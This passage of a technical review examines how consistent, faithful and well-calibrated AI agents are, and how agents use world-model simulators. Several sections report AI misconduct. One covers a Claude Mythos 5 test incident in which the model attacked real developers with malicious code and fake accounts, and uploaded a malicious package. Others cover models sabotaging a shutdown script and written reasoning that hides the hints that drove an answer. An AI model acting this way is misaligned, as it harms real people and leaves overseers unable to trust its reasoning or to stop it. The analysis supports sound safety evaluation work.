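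Such variation can also violate the condition on information. Suppose half of the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk, and each run independently places a patient in the right group 75% of the time. One run states the risk, and another screens only the patients it places in the 40% group. Among patients with a stated risk of 40%, the actual risk averages 38% for those the second run screens and 30% for the others. The screening decision adds information only because it comes from a second reading of the same patient. Some of the violations that Yamin and colleagues measured may have arisen this way, and averaging several reports for each patient would reduce the effect.

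A tester could instead copy a run after it has finished reasoning, ask one copy for its probability and let the other act. Both copies would start from the same reasoning, and the stated probability could not influence the decision.

### How good decisions can come with bad arithmetic

The high concordance can coexist with the Dutch-book results, in which no model's probabilities were fully coherent, because noisy beliefs can guide decisions well even if they don't add up exactly. Suppose an agent's beliefs about its patients are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and each answer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a tester asks separately for the chance of disease and the chance of no disease, the sum will differ from 100% by almost 6 points on average, and nearly every pair of answers would allow a Dutch book. Yet with a decision threshold of one third, the error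 would change the decision for only about 4% of patients.

Noise can't fully explain the incoherence, because GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated its incoherent answers exactly. A consistent bias towards 50% in every answer could explain the errors that Zhu and Griffiths measured. It would also make the probabilities violate the rules of probability, but it would leave them in the right order. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities.

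Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities were coherent with each other, by checking whether its overall probability of disease equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for different kinds of patient, such as smokers and non-smokers. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

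The effect of the bad arithmetic depends on the task. A screening decision only requires the agent to be on the right side of one threshold, but a longer plan may require it to multiply several probabilities. Suppose an agent believes a traveller has a 90% chance of making each of three independent connections, but writes down 95% for each. It will put the chance of making all three at 86%, when its beliefs imply 73%.

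## Testing whether written reasoning is repeatable and governs action

Smolin and Wilder's experiment showed that a model's reasoning can lead to different conclusions about the same case. If a booking agent concludes in one run that a fare is refundable and in another that it isn't, at least one of its arguments is faulty. An agent that reasons the same way every time may still act on something other than its reasoning.

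### Right once and right every time

The simplest test of repeatability is *resampling*, or giving a model the same prompt in several fresh sessions. A tester can also reword the prompt, or write a close variant that needs the same skill but has different names, numbers or layout, and perhaps a different answer.

Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on a single try. If its errors are independent, it gets a question right four times in a row 81% of the time, and sixteen times in a row 44% of the time. If it instead always fails the same 5% of questions, its single-try score is the same, but it gets the other 95% right every time.

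Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both kinds of success. Their 544 prompts are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and form 136 families, each with one original prompt and three close variants. They ran every prompt six times. If a model answers c of n tries correctly, the chance that k tries drawn from them are all correct is

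C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers out of six, the score for four tries is 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four prompts. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24 therefore scores only one third for the family.

| Model | One try | Four tries at the same prompt | Four tries at all four prompts |
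|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. If their errors were independent, that average would have been about 60%, so these models are more consistent than their single-try scores suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely fell when it had to answer the same prompt correctly four times. It lost most of its family score on a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model never got right and the rest from prompts it got right only sometimes.

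The benchmark measures whether a model is consistently right, which differs from whether it is consistent, since a model that gives the same wrong answer six times has not contradicted itself. The variants also differ in difficulty more than intended. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. That variant is probably harder than the others, so failing it is weak evidence that a model treats equivalent situations differently.

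Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that some earlier model had failed, so everyday error rates should be lower than in these tests. People answered the original prompts correctly 90.8% of the time on a single try, but nobody measured how often the same person would get a whole family right repeatedly. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, which are closer to a booking agent's work, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure.

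More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual prompts. Low repeatability can therefore come from too little reasoning as well as from a muddled understanding of the problem. A tester should repeat a failed test at higher reasoning effort before attributing the failure to muddled understanding.

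### Contradicting oneself under resampling

A coherent agent can give different answers to the same question without contradicting itself. For example, it may pick either of two equally good seats if the user hasn't chosen one. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such cases by using 175 short questions that have a single clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious good answer. One example is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled 20 answers to each question and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort them into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

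If a share pₖ of the answers takes position k, the spread of positions is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

and e to the power H gives the effective number of positions. Twenty compatible answers give 1, an even split between two positions gives 2, and a split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2.

The 16 general-purpose models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged 1.06 positions. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. *Narrow finetunes*, which are models trained further on one restricted kind of data, did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one.

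This matters because safety research often uses such finetunes to represent a model with a stable bad goal. A model may have no stable goal to study if it produces a claim to seek power in one answer and an offer to improve the world in the next. Lost ability may explain part of the contradiction, since the insecure-code model also scored 16 points lower on a school mathematics test. But other finetunes contradicted themselves with no drop on that test. Mixing harmless examples into the training data restored consistency in the two models where Graham and colleagues tried it.

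The low figure for general-purpose models is harder to interpret. Developers train these models on exactly this kind of question, so a model could repeat a learned answer every time without having a consistent view of anything else. Twenty samples can also miss rare lapses. If a model contradicts its usual position once in a hundred answers, there is an 82% chance that none of the twenty samples will show it. Graham and colleagues accept that a low score doesn't guarantee that a model is coherent.

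They also asked 20 factual questions with irrelevant additions, such as a threat or the offer of a tip. Every general-purpose model kept the same position on at least 17 of them. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities shifted a lot when Andrews and Sarkar added stray remarks. These findings are compatible, since a model can move from 60% to 75% without changing its yes-or-no answer.

### A secret that nobody wrote down

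An agent may also have to keep to a choice it hasn't stated. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this with a version of twenty questions. A model received ten numbers or ten objects, secretly picked one, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, only in the copy, which item it had picked.

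GPT-4o changed its pick on 43% of turns when picking numbers and 23% when picking objects, and at least once in every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning, named a different number on every turn. Neither model contradicted its earlier answers in the number game. A model can switch between 12 and 48 without anyone noticing if both fit the answers so far.

The models may never have made a choice, so the drift in their picks doesn't show that they forgot one. The prompt is a language model's only memory between calls, and it contained only the candidates and the answers. When the researchers added the chosen item to the prompt, the picks stopped drifting. The measure is also sensitive, because a very small shift in probability can change a model's top pick when two items are almost equally likely.

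The models in this experiment are all old, but the difficulty comes partly from the harness. If an agent chooses row 15 in hidden reasoning and the harness drops that reasoning before the next call, the agent has no record of its choice to follow. A tester who sees such an agent change its choice should first check whether the original choice was still in the prompt.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

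Two agents can be wrong equally often, or by equally much, in very different ways. Suppose the true fare is £100. One agent always estimates £110. Another estimates £90 half the time and £110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, which splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the agent's average answer and the truth. *Variance* is the average squared distance between the agent's answers and their average. The first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance, so averaging many answers would correct the second agent but not the first.

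*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to the question of how advanced AI will fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while one that fails differently each time has high variance. The paper called the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It measured this share for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples each.

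The share of variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a higher share of variance, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. However, larger reasoning budgets slightly lowered the share for most models. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is unsure, rather than the cause of its scattered errors. It is also possible that, for some questions, a long argument can make several answers plausible while a short one can do so for only one answer.

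In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of error on easy questions and a slightly larger share on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate scattered errors, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Graham and colleagues object to the measure itself. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split based on the logarithms of probabilities, in which a model's central answer is close to its most common one. If the most common answer is correct, the bias almost disappears and nearly all the remaining error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues ran the published code on made-up sets of nine answers:

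| How the nine answers fell | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three on one wrong answer and two on the other | 0.997 |
| Three on each of the three options | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight on the same wrong answer | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, worse than a model that answers at random. The score can therefore rise because larger models are right more often. Graham and colleagues returned to the hardest fifth of one benchmark and measured more directly how often answers differed between samples. On all four measures, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest.

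This is a strong reason to reject the claim that larger models behave less coherently. It is a weaker objection to the finding about length, because longer questions are harder, and a larger share of wrong majority answers should lower the score. In addition, the programming result uses ordinary squared error, which doesn't have this flaw.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes using the measure to draw conclusions about safety. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have almost total error-incoherence, yet it would hardly ever fail and could pursue a goal very effectively. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that this would still be a better position, because whatever wrong goals the model pursued would differ from run to run. He acknowledges that this reply covers errors but not a goal that developers trained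 in by mistake. Another member of the team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. For someone judging an agent, the measure indicates whether running the agent several times and combining the answers would help. Hägele and colleagues found that variance falls in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but some actions, such as paying for a flight, cannot be averaged.

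### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

An agent that writes the same argument every time may still have reached its conclusion in another way. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. One test is to ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

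In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention hints in their written reasoning, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for the hinted answer.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave an argument for each answer. The rate of such patterns was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The hint test gives a very different rate for the same model because it counts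 only answers that a hint has changed, while this test counts ordinary questions.

A tester can also alter a step in the reasoning and check whether the decision changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. For an agent that has written "the fare is refundable", the tester could change this to "non-refundable" and see whether the agent still buys the ticket. An unchanged decision suggests that the line had no effect, though the agent may instead have noticed the error and corrected it.

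That variation may arise because a model can take a professor's hint without writing anything down, but can't multiply several large numbers without working space. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation group METR used hints that were hard to decode, and the models nearly always wrote out the decoding. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple preference for the first hotel on a list.

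Correct reasoning doesn't always determine a model's final answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, an automatic judge examined 132 cases in which models made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them (32%), the model derived the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Nearly all 132 mistakes came from the smallest models. The hint test reveals the opposite failure, in which the argument fits the answer but didn't cause it.

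### When an omitted cause matters

An agent's explanation is incomplete if it omits a cause of the agent's conclusion, but the conclusion may still be sound. A mathematician can guess a theorem from a picture and then prove it without mentioning the picture, and anyone can check the proof without knowing where the idea came from. Similarly, if an agent's written steps are valid and start from true premises, they support its conclusion whatever made the agent write them.

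Most of an agent's arguments aren't proofs, but a tester can still check whether the stated reasons predict what the agent will do. Suppose an agent chooses between two flights and writes that it prefers the first because of the shorter layover. The booking site also labels that flight "recommended", which the agent doesn't mention. The tester can move the label to the other flight and ask the agent to choose again. If it still picks the shorter layover, the omission was harmless. If it switches to the newly labeled flight and praises the legroom, its stated reasons don't predict its choices, and its inference is only as reliable as the label.

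When a model's written reasoning leaves out what actually determines its answers, its accuracy depends on that hidden cause. A model that secretly follows a leaked answer key will be right nearly every time, but its explanations don't show whether it could solve the problems alone. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly by itself but instead follows a user's guesses that are right half the time, its accuracy drops to 50%, though every explanation may still read well.

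A mention rate of 25% means that a tester can't find a model's unreliable inferences by reading its reasoning, not that 75% of its inferences are unreliable. To find the unreliable ones, the tester has to vary the suspected cause and record how often the answer changes and how often the new answer is right.

### Judging one way and acting another

A tester can apply the same method to decisions by listing the commitments in an agent's reasoning, such as "I will ask before paying", and comparing them with its next irreversible action. The agent that correctly reported walls and then walked into them is a small example of a mismatch between what an agent writes and what it does.

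According to Graham and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found in 2026 that the preferences a model states don't predict how it behaves on real tasks, and Trhlik and co-authors found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task. Neither result clearly shows a breach of enkrasia, the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do. Someone can prefer tea to coffee without believing that they ought to drink tea, and a value that a model expresses in one task may be absent in another.

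Unclear instructions can also make a model's actions seem to conflict with its judgement. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and co-authors in which models had to solve problems and also allow someone to shut them down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. The models had apparently resolved two conflicting instructions in a way the testers didn't intend.

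### An attack on a real software project

The best-documented recent case began in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

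Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it told them, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

This looks like a failure of enkrasia, but enkrasia concerns what an agent believes it *ought* to do, and "This would harm real people" is a belief about consequences. An agent could accept the harm and still judge that its task came first. That would be a terrible judgement, but acting on it would be coherent. Given how these models are trained, Mythos 5 probably would have said that it ought not to attack, but the tester has to ask it to confirm this.

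The agent that attacked may also have held different beliefs from the agent that answered the question. While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. If it believed this, its actions were consistent with its beliefs, and the fault lay in how it had formed them. The evidence for this belief was poor. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet the agent still treated the developers on GitHub as part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues call such justifications invalid. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in a separate incident, where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

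The model's false belief that it was in a simulation would explain the attacks only if the model attacked because of it. A tester could check this by adding strong evidence that the target is a real person outside the test, much as one alters a step in a chain of thought. Merely stating that the target is real might not be enough, because a test scenario could easily include that statement even if it were false. If the attack rate stayed the same, the decision to attack probably didn't depend on the belief, and the model would seem to have written the justification to fit an attack it was going to make anyway.

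AISI's replays are limited because they took place in simulations, where the model's belief that its targets were simulated was true, even if its reasons for it were bad. In the original incident the belief was false. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI said in August that it did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. That is sensible for safety, since a model that can reason its way to this belief during a test can do so elsewhere, but it doesn't settle which requirement of rationality the model broke.

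The questioning may also create part of the gap. Asking whether an attack would harm someone draws the model's attention to harm, and training rewards a cautious reply. A tester could ask the same question about obviously fictional targets. If the model still answers that real people would suffer, its answer is a habit and reveals little about how it understood the situation.

It seems more likely that the agent misjudged its situation, perhaps because of what it was already trying to do, than that it clearly judged it should not attack and did so anyway. A stronger test would copy a run just before its first harmful action. One copy would continue, and the others would each answer one question: whether the targets are real, whether the action would harm them, whether the instructions permit it, or whether the agent ought to take it. If the copies answered that the targets were real and that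 the agent ought to stop, but the original run attacked anyway, that would be good evidence of a failure of enkrasia. The tester would need many runs, because Mythos 5 stayed within the limits of the test in 34 of the original 43.

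## Giving an agent an explicit world model

An agent that misjudges what its next action will do can consult a simulator before acting. The simulator may be ordinary code, like the programs that agents write to explain an unknown game, or a language model that predicts the environment's response. A simulator can help an agent that predicts badly, but not one that ignores its own correct predictions.

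### Planning with a simulator

At each step, the agent proposes a few actions, and the simulator predicts what the environment would return after each. The agent compares these predictions with its goal and carries out the most promising action. It then checks the real result against the prediction. If they differ, it corrects its record of the state and plans again.

Suppose a user needs a navy cabin bag for under £50 before flying to Lisbon. Bag A costs £42 in black, and the shop shows prices for other colours only after a click. The agent considers two actions.

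| Action | Simulator's prediction | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose navy for bag A | Navy, £42 | Navy, £54 |
| Open the page for bag B | Navy, £47 | Navy, £47 |

The agent tries bag A first because it looks £5 cheaper. The real page shows £54, which is over budget, so the agent records the correct price and switches to bag B. The wrong prediction wasted one click, but if the action had been a non-refundable purchase, the agent would have corrected the price too late.

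When a simulator makes an action look worse than it is, the error is harder to notice than when it makes one look better, because the agent rarely takes the action and sees the real result. If navy bag A costs £42 but the simulator predicts £54, the agent buys bag B for £47 and never opens the page that would have revealed the mistake.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes this kind of planning from using the simulator as a *verifier*, which only screens or rewrites an action the agent has already proposed. The number of predictions needed for planning grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With five possible actions at each of three steps, a full search needs 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 predictions.

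Predicting the result of each candidate action can help an agent even when it looks only one step ahead. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on WebShop, a mock online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a description. With five candidate actions per step, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 14.5% to about 25%, and GPT-4o's from 19% to about 26%. The predictions may not explain the whole gain, because the planning agents also made seven model calls per step, and listing five options and choosing among them might have helped by itself. Giving the agent predictions that belong to other actions, with the same number of calls, could test this.

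### How well language models simulate

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as simulators in five text environments. They trained two small models on records of GPT-4o's attempts, including failed ones. They measured fidelity by *exact match*, the share of predictions that reproduce the next observation word for word and correctly indicate whether the task is complete.

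They also tested long runs. An agent works through a whole task inside the simulator, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is

success rate on replay / success rate when the agent works in the real environment

The table shows exact match for the best general-purpose model, given three examples, and for the trained Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the trained model's average consistency ratio over seven agents.

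| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained model | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to online services) | 0% | 48.9% | – |

Training made a large difference, though the prompted models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. The ratio is low on WebShop mainly because the simulator has to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulated runs from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

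Agents on WebShop simulated the checkout before buying, to test whether the simulator could prevent irreversible mistakes. An agent bought the product only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 110 test tasks, so this may be only six more correct purchases. More checks did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 29.4% with up to ten.

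The simulator had learned from records of whether each purchase was correct, which a real shop does not keep. The check may therefore work largely as a second, learned judgment of whether the product fits the request, rather than as a prediction of what the shop will do.

How well a simulator works also depends on which actions its training data cover. The one trained only on GPT-4o's runs did worse with weaker agents, which take actions GPT-4o would not. In SciWorld, GPT-4o mini's consistency ratio was 0.49 with a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs, and 0.81 with one trained on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. Training data should therefore include agents' mistakes, because good predictions matter most just after an agent makes one.

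### When a closer match is a worse prediction

The trained simulator matched the real environment's text word for word less often in TextWorld than in WebShop, yet its TextWorld runs transferred much better to the real environment. One reason is that many wordings can describe the same room. Word-for-word matching also gives every word equal weight, although some words matter more than others to an agent looking for one product.

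Huang and colleagues showed that scores based on a page's text can miss whether the agent can still take its next action. They made two altered versions of WebShop pages, removing irrelevant products from the first and only the product the agent was about to click from the second. A measure of shared words gave the first version 0.80 and the second 0.96, although only the second made the next action impossible. GPT-4o, used to judge the text, also scored the second version higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.47 for the first.

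They propose that a simulator should instead preserve what the agent does. For an agent π with history h, a predicted observation ŝ is *functionally consistent* with the real observation s if

π( · | h, ŝ) = π( · | h, s)

that is, if the agent is equally likely to take each action after either one. Because many agents don't reveal these probabilities, Huang and colleagues use a fixed reference model and a single recorded action a*. Their reward is

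R = −| ℓ(a* | h, ŝ) − ℓ(a* | h, s) |

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that the reference model gives the recorded action. Suppose the action is one token long and has a probability of 80% on the real page. If a predicted page lowers this to 75%, e to the power R is 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94. If the predicted page leaves out the product and the probability falls to 1%, the score is about 0.01. A page that makes the right action too obvious also loses points.

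This resembles the Myhill–Nerode idea of treating two histories alike when the same things can follow, but it depends on one agent's behaviour rather than on the rules of the world. That dependence is a weakness because, if the reference model doesn't use delivery dates, a simulator can generate false ones without losing any reward, and the user's bag may arrive after the flight.

Huang and colleagues also improved the test of long runs by measuring the share of tasks solved in the real environment that the agent also solved on replay. The consistency ratio compares only totals, so it can be high even when the agent solves different tasks in the two settings. With Li and colleagues' simulator, Qwen3-8B had a ratio of 0.83 on WebShop, but it solved only 10 of its 29 real-shop successes on replay. Training the simulator further with the new reward raised this to 14. The share rose from 76%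 to 84% for GPT-4o and barely changed for GPT-5. The improvement for Qwen3-8B may not be robust, because it mostly disappeared with other reference models and the researchers trained each simulator only once. Planning with the new simulator solved only one to three more tasks out of 200 than planning with the old one.

The clearest benefit of the new simulator was that it produced fewer false successes. One very small agent solved none of 200 TextWorld tasks in the real environment, but appeared to solve 85 in the original simulator and 19 in the new one. Testing an agent only in a simulator may therefore measure how often the simulator counts failures as successes.

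### Qwen-AgentWorld and training on prediction

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) extends the approach to seven domains: tool servers, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The team trained two models on more than ten million records of agents' interactions, then taught them to reason in writing before each prediction and rewarded them for accurate predictions.

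Its benchmark, AgentWorldBench, has 2,170 prediction tasks. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real observation and scores it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. To score well on consistency, a prediction must agree with itself and with earlier turns. For example, if the agent deleted a file earlier, the file should be missing from the next directory listing. Computed results must match exactly, but unpredictable details, such as process numbers, only have to be plausible.

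The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7 out of 100 on its developers' own benchmark, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8. Three judge models all rated format and consistency highest of the five dimensions and factuality lowest, so these simulators tend to be more coherent than accurate.

A high consistency score is also easier to get because each prediction follows a real history. The test doesn't measure whether a simulator stays consistent with its own earlier predictions over a long run. It also scores the whole observation at once, whereas *GlobeBench* (2026) builds each test item to isolate one skill, which should make it easier to tell whether a model lost track of the state or got a fact wrong.

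The Qwen Team then used the simulator to train agents. Training in 4,000 simulated environments raised a smaller model's score on QwenClawBench from 47.9 to 55.0, while training with an ordinary language model as the simulator resulted in a score of 47.8. On Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 software applications, training without instructions for the simulator lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. Adding instructions on how the simulator should respond, including which errors to inject and which results to withhold, raised the score to 36.1.

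An agent can even benefit from training in a simulator that departs from reality. One agent practiced searching in fictional worlds, where the result summaries never contained the full answer. It learned to open about four pages per task and scored 50.3% on a test of real web research. An agent trained with a live search engine learned to open only about 1.5 pages per task and scored 45.6%.

In another experiment, the Qwen Team trained the agent itself to predict observations. Without further training, it improved on all seven agent benchmarks tested, for example from 33.3% to 39.6% on terminal tasks. The predictions it wrote down during those tasks were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting a mailing list's address. The original model wrongly predicted that a new delivery route would solve the problem, and ran out of time. The trained model predicted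 that the server would check the recipient before the route, and fixed the list of recipients.

The Qwen Team concludes that better prediction caused the better results. That is plausible, but the training also gives the agent practice in reasoning and using long prompts, and the team did not compare it with an agent trained for the same amount on something else. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two other studies replaced the correct predictions in such training with mismatched or meaningless ones, much of the gain remained.

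### Agents that ignore or misread a perfect simulator

An accurate simulator doesn't help an agent that doesn't know when to consult it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can read images experiment on an exact copy of their environment. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, navigating a house, controlling a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently.

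| Model | Runs in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Average success fell for six of the nine models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-5 did benefit where mistakes were permanent, with its success rate rising from 0.77 to 0.89 on the frozen lake and from 0.06 to 0.14 in Sokoban. When the researchers required every agent to simulate before acting, performance fell on all four tasks.

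Qian and colleagues found that agents repeated the same simulations without making progress, misinterpreted the results, or lost sight of the task. Agents also often used the simulator to confirm a first guess instead of comparing alternatives. Runs with more simulations failed more often, although hard tasks could cause both the extra simulations and the failures.

The set-up may explain part of the harm. In the published procedure, a simulation uses one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real action does, so an agent that simulates every move can make only half as many real ones. The harness also adds simulated results to the same history as real ones. This makes state tracking harder, because the agent has to distinguish a simulated "the box is now in the corner" from a real one.

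These models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol has since planned successfully with a program it wrote for an ARC-AGI-3 game. After training on 531 successful runs, one small model used the simulator more often and improved slightly on familiar tasks, but not on an unfamiliar one.

The checkout experiment probably worked better because the agent had fewer decisions to make. The harness fixed when to simulate (before buying) and how to use the result (buy only if the simulator predicted success). *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a system that applies the same principle by showing the agent only forecasts in which the world model has high confidence. In one set-up, these forecasts changed the agent's intended action in only 5.3% of about 18,000 steps. This low rate could mean that the agent ignored the forecasts or that its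 first choice was usually right, so a tester would have to check whether the changed actions were better.

### Does payment cause shipment?

A simulator trained on records can predict those records well and still be wrong about what an agent's action would do. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give the example of a shop whose records show that shipment usually follows payment. Payment might authorise shipment, or it might reserve stock, which then leads to shipment, so that paying for a sold-out item would not get it shipped. Something missing from the records might also trigger both payment and shipment.

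Suppose the omitted cause is a clerk who approves half of all orders. Approved orders are likely to go through both payment and shipment, but payment itself has no effect on shipment. A thousand orders might look like this:

| Order | Paid | Paid and shipped | Unpaid | Unpaid but shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (500) | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| Not approved (500) | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

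A simulator that has only the bottom row will predict that taking payment raises the chance of shipment from 18% to 82%. Now suppose an agent takes payment on orders chosen at random. Half of them have approval, so the chance of shipment is

P(shipped | do(paid)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

The notation do(paid) means that the agent makes the payment happen, rather than finding an order that is already paid for. The chance would also be 50% without payment.

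Another million records of the same kind would only bring the simulator's estimate closer to 82%. Song and Cai prove that when an unrecorded cause affects both the action and the result in this way, a predictor fitted to the records has an extra squared error equal to the average squared gap between the two predictions. Here the gap is 0.32, so the extra error is about 0.10, on top of an unavoidable 0.25.

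The shop could fix this by recording approvals. The simulator's data would then show that 90% of approved orders ship with or without payment. The agent could also experiment in a test system. If taking payment on randomly chosen orders doesn't change how many ship, payment doesn't cause shipping. If it does change the number, the agent can set the stock to zero and take payment again to find out whether the effect depends on stock.

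This problem should be smaller when the records come from language-model agents and include everything the agent saw. Apart from chance, the agent's choice then depends only on information the simulator also has. Records of people at work carry more risk, because a clerk may act on a phone call that never appears in the log.

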